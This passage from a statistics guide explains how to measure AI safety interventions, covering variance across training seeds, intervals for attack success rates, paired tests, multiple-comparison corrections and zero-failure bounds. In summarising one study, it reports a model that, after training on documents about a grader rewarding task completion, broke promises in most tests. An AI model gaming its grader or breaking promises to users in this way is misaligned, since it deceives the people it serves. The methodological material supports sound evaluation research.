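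Fraser and colleagues found safety scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks because it was the widest among 20 combinations of model, training data and training length. If the five models had been identical and their answers to the 440 prompts independent, their scores would typically have spanned about 5 points, and the widest of 20 such spans would have been around 8 points, not much less than the 9 observed.

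The same study gives better reasons to repeat training. The Llama models were more harmful on average when sampled at a higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model could have concluded the opposite. A larger effect didn't depend on the seed, since further training on ordinary instructions made the models more harmful than the originals in every setting.

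Friedrich and colleagues designed a check that could separate the two kinds of randomness. They trained a model five times on data with no images flagged as unsafe, and five times on data with 1.2% of images flagged. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images under each of five generation seeds, which fix the random choices made when producing images. This gave a five-by-five grid of unsafe rates for each kind of data.

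The training seed accounted for 55% of the variance among models trained on the filtered data, but only 6% among those trained on the unfiltered data. The total spread was also about four times as large in the filtered models. The five filtered runs had averages from 14.5% to 19.3%, while the unfiltered runs' averages all fell between 21.6% and 22.0%. If these results are right, a developer who measures seed noise only in untreated models could badly underestimate it in treated ones.

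In both grids, the first row is identical to the first column. Separate measurements would almost never match like that, so some of the cells are probably copies. In another check in the same work, with two training seeds and a smaller set of prompts, the final unsafe rates on the filtered data were 15.62% and 15.60%. But at a checkpoint shortly before the end of training, the same two runs were 1.8 points apart, so their near-perfect agreement at the end was partly luck.

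The published confidence intervals, 16.7% to 18.8% for filtered data and 21.5% to 22.1% for unfiltered, match a calculation that treats the 25 cells in each grid as independent, even though there were only five training runs of each kind. If we take the grids at face value and use one average per run, the interval for filtered data widens to about 15.3% to 20.1%. The estimated benefit of filtering is then 4.1 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.6 to 6.5. The main conclusion still holds, but the estimates are much less precise.

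In other work, repeated training runs gave similar results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models do what they believe an automated grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, then measured its behaviour. To check repeatability, they trained the same model five times on different samples of documents. At the end of training, the share of answers showing the coding style in question ranged from 82% to 86% across the five runs.

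Each of those percentages came from about 200 to 245 answers. With samples that small, the scores of five identical models would typically have spanned more than 4 points, so the results show no visible sign of noise from training. But the document samples shared 81% to 84% of their contents, and Højmark and colleagues call the spread a lower bound. The check also used one model and an earlier version of their recipe, and it varied the documents rather than the optimiser's seed. It provides good evidence that slightly changing the documents did little harm in that setting, but only weak evidence about how much fully independent runs would vary.

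How much variation a study finds also depends on which stages of training it repeats. In the 150 models of Chang and colleagues, the choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often attacks succeeded, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later stages for the remaining 19%. These estimates have wide intervals, but taken at face value they imply that a developer who repeats only the later stages would see little more than a third of the variance between complete runs on the same data.

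Pretraining mattered even more for *which* attacks succeeded. Across prompts, the attack success rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.78 for models pretrained on different data. This explains the last row of the first table. If the developer repeats its safety training ten times on one chat model, it learns a lot about that model but still has only one sample for testing the claim that the method makes chat models safer.

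### What sampling the same model again can test

Papers often say that a result holds "across five seeds" without making clear what the seeds controlled. A training seed gives a new model, while a generation seed only gives new answers from the same model. In the formula above, sampling more answers from the same model reduces *C* but does not change *A*.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses five generation seeds. The researchers made six models safer by rescaling some of their internal weights, and ran a 100-prompt attack test five times on each model before and after the change. Safety rates after the change had a standard deviation of at most 3.6 points, far less than the improvement. The researchers concluded that the gain was a genuine and repeatable property of the intervention. The test rules out a lucky draw of answers, and six different models provide stronger evidence than one.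 But it couldn't show whether the method would pick equally good weights to rescale in a copy of the same model retrained from scratch.

Sampling again is still useful as a quick first check. If five rounds of sampling from the developer's new model gave 4, 9, 3, 8 and 6 harmful answers out of 40, the measurement would need fixing before the training seed was worth discussing. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling this way in *SHARD*. They trained models to give more helpful but still safe answers to sensitive questions, sampled one trained version five times, and stated that this did not replace retraining with several seeds.

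Some recent papers do retrain, usually three times and only for part of the work. *HARC* (2026) trained its own safety method with three seeds but ran each competing method once. The three runs show whether its method is stable, but not how much of its lead over a competitor comes from an unlucky run of the competitor's method. We can't assume that every method has the same spread, since one arm seemed far noisier than the other in the image generators above.

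In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They used three seeds for one of their models and ran nearly everything else once. They compared the differences in their results with the spread between seeds and described some of the smaller differences as noise. This is a sensible compromise when repeating every experiment is impractical, but a spread based on three runs is very uncertain.

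The *Curriculum Learning* study trained three versions of each method, attacked each version once, and reported the spread across versions. It attributes that spread to training alone. But for attacks that are run from scratch against each model, the spread also includes randomness from the attack, because a lucky attack can make a version look weak. This doesn't matter for judging the method, because a confidence interval for the method should reflect the total spread between runs, whatever its causes.

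### A comparison with three seeds per arm

Suppose the developer now trains six versions from the same starting model, three without the safety examples and three with them, using a different seed each time. It then tests all six on the same 100 new prompts. The attack success rates are 30%, 22% and 35% without the safety examples, and 10%, 19% and 13% with them.

If the developer had done only one run of each kind, it would have seen one of nine possible pairs of results. The largest fall among them is 25 points, from 35% to 10%, and the smallest is 3 points, from 22% to 19%. The original result, a fall from 30% to 10%, is among the larger ones.

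The analysis needs only the six rates. The averages are 29% and 14%, so the difference is 15 points. The variances between runs are 43 and 21 (in squared percentage points), which gives a standard error of √(43/3 + 21/3), or about 4.6 points. With so few runs, the estimate of the spread is uncertain, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom (six runs minus two averages) gives 2.78. The margin is then 12.8 points, and the 95% interval is about 2 to 28 points.

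An analyst who ignored which training run each answer came from would compare 87 harmful answers in 300 with 42 in 300 and get an interval from about 9 to 21 percentage points. This interval is half as wide as the one that accounts for runs because it treats the 600 answers as if each came from a separate run. The wider interval allows for new runs, but it still applies only to these 100 prompts. To cover new prompts as well, the developer would need a hierarchical model that includes variation across both runs and prompts.

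A *t* test on the six rates gives a p-value of about 0.03. The test assumes that scores from repeated runs follow a bell curve, and three runs per arm are too few to check this. The assumption would be false for a recipe that usually works but occasionally fails badly, as the Greek one seemed to.

A *permutation test* avoids that assumption. If the safety examples made no difference, any three of the six rates would have been equally likely to be labelled "with safety examples". There are 20 ways to choose three rates from six. The actual labels put the three lowest rates together, which is the most extreme choice in one direction, and one other choice is equally extreme in the opposite direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1.

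The smallest two-sided p-value this test can give with three runs per arm is 0.1. Rates of 90%, 91% and 92% against 1%, 2% and 3% would have given the same value. With four runs per arm, there are 70 ways to split the runs between the arms, and the minimum falls to about 0.03. If a paper with three runs per arm reports a two-sided p-value below 0.05, it has either assumed something about the shape of the scores or counted something other than runs.

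Pairing runs that share a seed across the two arms can reduce noise if seeds that do well in one arm also tend to do well in the other. But pairing also raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. With three pairs, the differences can have only eight patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs. Reveron-Fonseca used 20 shared seeds for the main comparisons in the study of game-playing agents.

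### When one training run is enough

Many decisions concern one finished model. A company about to release a model needs to know how that model behaves, not whether another training seed would have produced a worse one. The sample size is then the number of prompts or attack campaigns. The company just shouldn't generalize the result to its method, and it has to test again after retraining.

One run can also show that something is possible. If a single model trained with a safety recipe still gives out instructions for making a nerve agent, the recipe doesn't reliably prevent that, but a single model that refuses doesn't show that the recipe always works. Interventions that involve no training, such as a new system prompt or a list of blocked words, have no training seed, though a filter that is itself a trained model does.

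A very large effect can make repeated runs unnecessary even for a claim about the method. Højmark and colleagues used one training run per setting for their main results. A late version of OpenAI's o3 model broke a promise in 87% of tests after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. Chance differences between runs could explain this 78-point gap only if the standard deviation between seeds were close to 30 points, several times the estimates above. For an earlier version of the model, the rates were 40% and 24%. A standard deviation of 6 points would put that 16-point gap in doubt, so it needs repeated runs far more than the first gap does.

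The developer in the running example can make a similar calculation by assuming that the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, as in the table of margins. Its old model is a fixed starting point, so only the new model varies with the seed. The interval for the 20-point fall then widens from about 2–37 points to about 1–39. Testing only 40 prompts leaves so much uncertainty that the seed adds little to it, so the developer should first test more prompts. With 4,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval would be about 12–28 points, and nearly all of the remaining uncertainty would come from having trained only once.

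The borrowed figure is the weak point, because a developer with a single run has no data of its own on the spread between seeds. Estimates of that spread from other projects range from too small to detect to more than 4 points, and it can differ between two arms of the same experiment. If full-size runs are too expensive, several runs of a smaller model trained in the same way are probably the best available guide. Chang and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that the pretraining run had broadly similar effects in models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. However, all of those models are far smaller than the ones companies release.

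## Intervals and tests for small comparisons

Most error bars on AI test results come from a single formula, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This *Wald interval* relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. In the running example, the interval is 16% to 44% for the old model, which gave 12 harmful answers in 40, and 1% to 19% for the new model, which gave 4 in 40.

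The formula works badly with few prompts, and worse when the rate is near 0 or 100%. A count can't fall below zero, so its distribution is lopsided when harmful answers are rare, but the interval is always symmetric. For one harmful answer in 40, it runs from −2% to 7%. The formula also estimates the spread from the same data as the rate, so a test that happens to find few harmful answers gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If it finds none, the interval has zero width. If the true rate is 2%, nearly half of all 40-prompt tests would find no harmful answers, and the 95% interval would contain the true rate only 55% of the time.

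Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests of each at four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, which is the interval's *coverage*. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals had a coverage of only 92.5%, so they missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage even in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using one or the other.

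The Bayesian result is partly due to how the simulations were designed. A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before the test. The interval has exactly the right coverage on average if the true rates come from that distribution, as they did in the main simulations. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true rates that didn't match the prior. Some of the Bayesian intervals became too wide, but their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the CLT intervals.

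### Intervals for one rate

The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. For each candidate rate θ, it takes the standard error from the candidate, √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*), instead of from the data. It keeps θ if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with *z* = 1.96, gives the two limits:

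[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 4 harmful answers in 40, the interval is centred on 13.5% with a half-width of 9.5 points, so it runs from 4% to 23%. The centre is the rate the developer would get after adding about two harmful and two harmless imaginary answers. This keeps the interval between 0 and 100% and stops its width from shrinking to zero.

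The *Clopper–Pearson interval* applies the same idea with exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit, 23.7%, is the true rate at which 4 or fewer harmful answers would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit, 2.8%, is the true rate at which 4 or more would have that probability. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but because counts are whole numbers, the coverage is usually higher and the interval wider than necessary.

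The Bayesian interval for a single rate uses a beta distribution. With a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, *x* harmful answers in *n* give Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*). For the new model this is Beta(5, 37), and its middle 95% runs from 4.1% to 23.1%. Unlike a confidence interval, this *credible interval* has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior.

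| Method | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 40 | Coverage with 40 prompts and a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 15.8% to 44.2% | 0.7% to 19.3% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 55% |
| Wilson | 18.1% to 45.4% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 16.6% to 46.5% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 99% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 18.1% to 45.5% | 4.1% to 23.1% | 0.6% to 12.9% | 95% |

The Wilson interval is a good default for a single attack success rate. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing agents that operate computers, recommends it even with as few as three runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of the rates it reports are close to zero. The Wilson interval's coverage is approximate, however, and falls slightly below 95% for some true rates.

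Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when someone has to promise that the harmful rate is below a limit, because a falsely narrow interval is then worse than a wide one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to harmful outputs and notes that, when these are rare, proving that the rate is above zero can take an extremely large number of samples. The beta interval is useful when the developer has defensible prior information or wants to combine rates into another quantity, such as an odds ratio.

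### Prompts that come in groups

All four methods assume independent answers. If the 40 prompts came from 8 templates, a *beta-binomial* model can allow for the grouping. It gives each template its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ. A second number, *d*, controls how much the templates differ. Answers to two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 1/(1 + *d*), so a small *d* means some templates nearly always work and others almost never do.

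To compute an interval, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from a prior. They weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of successes in each group, and take the middle 95% of the weighted θ values. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this method had the right coverage across sample sizes. Adjusting the standard error for the grouping, a common remedy, still gave poor coverage in small samples.

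With only eight templates, however, the result can depend heavily on the prior for *d*. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that gives a probability of about 90% to a correlation above 0.3. That may be reasonable for templates that differ greatly, but a developer who adopts it should also report the interval under a prior that gives more probability to weaker correlations.

### Comparing two separate samples

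Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. In the running example, bars of one standard error run from 23% to 37% for the old model and from 5% to 15% for the new one, so they don't overlap, but the 95% Wilson intervals do. Neither comparison directly tests whether the models differ, so the developer needs an interval for the difference itself.

*Newcombe's interval* combines the two Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference between the two rates. The lower limit uses the distance from the old model's rate down to its lower Wilson limit (11.9 points) and the distance from the new model's rate up to its upper Wilson limit (13.1 points). Subtracting the square root of the sum of their squares from the 20-point difference leaves about 2 points. The upper limit uses the other two distances and comes to about 37 points.

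*Fisher's exact test* gives a matching p-value, about 0.048. With the total of 16 harmful answers held fixed, this is the probability that randomly dividing the 80 answers into two arms of 40 would put at least 12 of the harmful ones in the same arm. The test tends to be conservative, which means that it produces false positives less often than its nominal 5% rate but misses more real effects.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals here too, partly because they find Newcombe's harder to implement. With uniform priors on both rates, the 95% interval for the fall is about 2 to 36 points, and the probability that the new model's true rate is lower is 98.6%. This probability assumes the rater's marks are correct, and a sceptical prior would lower it.

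### Using the same prompts twice

The developer gave both models the same 40 prompts, so an analysis that treats the answers as two separate samples discards information. Only prompts that got a harmful answer from one model but not the other give direct evidence about which model is safer.

*McNemar's test* uses only the prompts whose results changed after the safety training. If the training had no effect, each of these results would be as likely to have worsened as improved. Suppose eight improved and none worsened. The two-sided p-value is the probability that eight fair coin flips all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008.

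The headline of 12 harmful answers against 4 doesn't reveal how many prompts changed. Five different results fit it:

| Improved | Worsened | Harmful from both | Exact McNemar p | Mid-p | 95% interval for the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 5 to 33 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 4 to 34 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 3 to 36 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 1 to 37 |
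| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0 to 38 |

The p-value in the last row is about ten times the one in the first, so a report has to give the paired counts. These counts also show whether the new model has new failures. In the first row, every prompt that produces harm with the new model also did so with the old one. In the last row, four prompts that the old model handled safely now produce harm. Some of that could be luck in the sampled answers, but the training could also have introduced new weaknesses, so the developer should test those four prompts again. Strong attacks tend to work on both models, which makes the last row less likely in practice, but the headline result can't rule it out.

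The table's *mid-p* column corrects for the exact test being conservative. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, so 12 against 4 gives 0.077 − 0.028, or 0.049. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the exact test's actual rate never exceeded 3.7%, and it averaged 0.9% with 30 or fewer pairs. The mid-p version's rate is not guaranteed in theory to stay below 5%, but it did in every scenario, and the test needed fewer pairs to detect the same effect. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact version.

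Their advice matters in a real medical example they discuss. Among 21 children who had a stem cell transplant, the number with overreactive airways rose from 2 to 8. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039. The developer's 11–3 and 12–4 results would each also be above 0.05 on the exact test and below it on the mid-p test, so the developer should choose the test before seeing the data. Readers who have the paired counts can run whichever test they prefer.

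The last column of the table uses the *Bonett–Price interval*. It adds one imaginary improved prompt and one imaginary worsened prompt before applying the usual formula for a paired difference. Like Wilson's adjustment, this keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when the data are sparse or one-sided.

### Recommendations for fewer than 100 items

For harmful-or-harmless scores and fewer than 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Bonett–Price for a paired difference and McNemar's mid-p for a single paired test, and it recommends Wilson for a single rate. Arawjo simulated tests with a wide range of score distributions and drew small samples from large real benchmarks. The paper introduces evalstats, a free software package that also corrects scores from automated judges.

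Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at these sizes. The method draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the estimate varies, so it can't allow for outcomes that the original sample missed. In the synthetic data, the standard bootstrap's 95% intervals for paired differences contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. These averages include many extreme cases, and coverage was higher on samples from real benchmarks, at 83% with 15 items and about 95% with 100. The bootstrap is therefore riskiest for very small or lopsided tests.

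The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely informed this minimum, and it is best read as a warning. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals can still be used for ten attack campaigns, but they will be very wide. The developer would learn more from running extra campaigns than from refining the analysis.

Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the Wald interval, the ordinary bootstrap and the value of Wilson's method. They disagree about paired comparisons, for which Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' results. In Arawjo's synthetic data, that method's intervals contained the true difference 97.4% of the time on average and 89.0% in the worst scenario. Bonett–Price intervals contained it 97.9% of the time on average and 91.7% in the worst scenario, with half as many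 false positives, and the method ran much faster. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items.

The gap is modest, and the Bayesian method detected real differences somewhat more often (24% against 20%). Arawjo also designed some scenarios so that nearly all the changes went in one direction. A successful safety intervention could easily produce such data, which favours Bonett–Price for the developer's test. Part of the disagreement is about taste. Arawjo prefers frequentist methods because priors can be hard for users to set and many readers expect p-values, but recommends a Bayesian interval for paired ratings on a five-point scale, where it performed best.

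### Several interventions or harm categories

Testing an intervention in several harm categories raises the chance of a fluke, just as running unreported tests does, even when the developer publishes every result. If an intervention does nothing and the developer tests it in five independent categories, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 23%.

Suppose the five categories give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with 0.01, so only the first result is significant. *Holm's* correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The second result is also significant under Holm's, because 0.012 is below 0.0125, but the third is not. Holm's is the better choice for p-values because it can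 find more significant results while, like Bonferroni, keeping the probability of any false positive at or below 5%.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the second smallest with 0.02 and so on, then finds the largest p-value that passes. That p-value and all smaller ones count as significant. Four of the five results remain significant under this procedure. It is useful for deciding which categories to investigate next, but it offers weaker protection against error in a public claim that the intervention works in each of them.

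Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. They should decide before seeing the results, since the grouping affects which ones remain significant. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studied whether models refuse differently when a prompt contains cues that they are being tested. Each of four models saw the same prompts with five cues in six languages. The researchers first used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, to test whether the cue made any difference. They applied Holm's correction separately to the 24 tests on harmful prompts and the 24 on harmless ones. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) divided 2,496 tests into 16 groups of 156. Without correction, 1,798 were significant, compared with 1,400 under Holm's method and 1,347 under Bonferroni.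 One p-value of 0.0025 became 0.39 after the Bonferroni correction.

Confidence intervals need a correction too. The *Šidák* method raises the confidence level of each interval so that together they have the intended coverage. For five comparisons, each interval needs a level of about 99%. If the 20-point fall were one of five such results, its Newcombe interval would widen from 2–37 points to about −3 to 41.

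The number of tests grows quickly when several interventions are compared with one another, because *K* arms form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for the intervals. For the p-values, he recommends Shaffer's method below 30 items and the Romano–Wolf method from 30 items upward. Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the fact that if two arms differ, a third can't be equal to both, so fewer of the remaining hypotheses can be true at once. Romano–Wolf uses resampling to account for the correlation between comparisons. Shaffer's is still the safer choice if any arm has fewer than five of the rarer outcome, as in the running example, where the new model has only four harmful answers.

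Arawjo also shows that such caution can make a bad prompt hard to rule out in a small test. He had a small model classify 120 support messages under eight different prompts, which form 28 pairs, and repeatedly drew 20 messages to simulate a small test. Choosing the top scorer by eye picked an inferior prompt 43% of the time. With Šidák-corrected bootstrap intervals, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of the draws. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of the draws, but the worst prompt could be ruled out in only 3%. With 80 messages, it could be ruled out in 97%.

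A result that isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons may still be real. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) compared average safety scores between harm categories using Tukey's method, which adjusts for testing every pair. The average score for child and animal abuse differed from that for malicious use by 0.168 (adjusted p = 0.035) and from that for hate speech by 0.161 (adjusted p = 0.052). These results are too similar to justify concluding that only the first difference exists.

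This matters most when a developer checks whether an intervention made any category worse. A strict correction makes false alarms less likely but real damage easier to miss. For that check, it is usually safer to run more prompts in any category that shows a warning sign before correction, and to save the strict correction for claims of success.

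## What zero observed failures rules out

The developer in the running example now puts a filter on the new model and sends it 40 fresh prompts. None gets a harmful answer, so the measured attack success rate is 0%. But a model with a low true rate will often give no harmful answers to 40 prompts, so the developer needs to know which true rates the result makes implausible.

If every prompt independently has probability *p* of getting a harmful answer, the probability of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

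(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. The rule is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975.

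For the developer's 40 prompts, the exact bound is 7.2%, and the shortcut gives 7.5%. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 attack prompts, zero failures would give a bound of 0.57%. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error at its upper limit, so for the same 40 prompts that limit is 8.8%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Keyhole surgery was growing rapidly at the time, and some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations.

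The developer's perfect score doesn't even show that the filter helps. Without the filter, the new model gave 4 harmful answers in 40, and Fisher's exact test comparing those 4 with the filter's 0 gives a p-value of 0.12.

The bound also depends on counting the relevant prompts. If only 3 of the 40 asked for help with biological weapons, the upper bound on the success rate of such requests is 63%. If the prompts share templates, the real bound is looser than the one the formula gives. We can't estimate how much looser from zero failures, because 40 identical results contain no information about correlation.

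Bounds for separate categories are hard to combine. With no failures on 40 prompts in each of five categories, the bound for each category is 7.2%, but the bound on the average failure rate is 1.5%, based on 0 failures in all 200 prompts. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

### An upper bound is a poor estimate

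The bound is the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show the problem with using it as a best guess. They use Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one reacts. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk, while the observed rate is zero. Neither number helps much in choosing between the agents.

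Winkler and his co-authors instead start from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound on the new risk is 0.11%, but the prior alone had already put it at 0.75%. A developer could use an earlier model's record in the same way, but a regulator who doubts that the two models are alike has no reason to accept the result.

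The standard, supposedly neutral priors give different bounds when there are no failures. For the developer's 0 in 40, the uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 7.0%, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 4.7%.

Assuming a high rate isn't always cautious either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder is below 2% if the test's false-positive rate is set at the rule-of-three bound, but about 5% if it is set at the average of a distribution based on expert advice and the screening record. Similarly, if a monitor has raised no false alarms in 13,000 harmless conversations, a developer who uses the upper bound as its false-alarm rate will find the first real alarm less credible than it is.

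### Strong evidence about common harms, weak evidence about rare ones

To work out how far a clean result should shift belief, the developer has to compare two possible rates. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For *n* harmless answers, with a worse rate *p*₁ and a better rate *p*₀, it is

[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

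Multiplying the prior odds of the worse rate by this ratio gives the new odds. The table shows the ratio for several pairs of rates and how far the probability of the worse rate falls if it starts at 50%.

| Worse rate / better rate | Ratio after 40 clean prompts | Probability of worse rate | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability of worse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 5% | 0.12 | 10% | below 0.001 | below 0.1% |
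| 1% / 0.5% | 0.82 | 45% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 0.98 | 49% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 0.998 | 50% | 0.97 | 49% |

If the true rate of harmful answers were 10%, the developer would expect four in 40, so seeing none would be surprising. The probability of seeing none is 67% at a rate of 1% and 82% at 0.5%, so seeing none does little to distinguish those two rates.

In July 2026, Kaur rearranged this formula to find how many clean prompts a claim needs. The table gives that number for four harm rates. In the rows on belief, the rival hypothesis is half the listed harm rate, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction.

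| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the worse rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three claims about a harm that occurs in 1% of answers. They are too few for any of the four claims if the harm occurs in 0.1% of answers, and a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum, and even that many wouldn't halve the odds at a harm rate of 0.001%. Which row a developer needs depends on the consequences of being wrong.

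Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm that could benefit if its customers lost faith in public benchmarks. But anyone can check the table with a calculator. The second row uses the rule of three in reverse (3 divided by 0.01 is 300), and the others follow from the likelihood ratio. The table assumes a rival rate half as high, and choosing a lower one would cut the requirement by only about half at most. With a rival rate close to zero, the tenfold shift at 1% would take 230 prompts instead of 458.

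One observed failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than zero failures, depending on the harm rates being compared. In a test of 520 prompts, zero failures multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54. Kaur calculates that when one rate is twice the other, the two results are equally informative if the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, one failure is the stronger evidence. For a test of 40 prompts, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1.7%.

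Kaur's comparison needs careful reading above the crossing. When the failure rates compared are 1% and 0.5%, zero failures is stronger evidence for the lower rate than one failure is, but a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate predicts about five. One reproducible example of a harm disproves the claim that a model never produces it, however many other prompts produce no failures.

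Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed, because few developers publish measured rates. The eight suites measure different things, and one tests wrongful refusals rather than harm. The sample sizes also depend on trials being roughly independent, and Kaur says that an adaptive method that finds rare harms with fewer trials would move the boundary.

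### Why a clean result needs a positive control

If a test finds no harmful answers, the model may be safe, but it's also possible that the attacks were weak, the judge missed the harm, or a bug cut off the replies. To separate these explanations, the developer can run a *positive control*, which uses the same attack and scoring on a model known to be unsafe to check that the attack succeeds there.

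This check establishes what the US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) calls *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but finding no difference doesn't, since two useless drugs would also look equally good. This is a problem in trials for depression and anxiety, where even drugs that doctors consider effective don't regularly beat placebo. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) therefore advises reviewers who read that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

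In the running example, the old model can serve as a rough control. If it gives about 12 harmful answers to the 40 fresh prompts, the test can detect a model that bad. If it gives none, the filtered model's clean result is almost no evidence that the intervention works.

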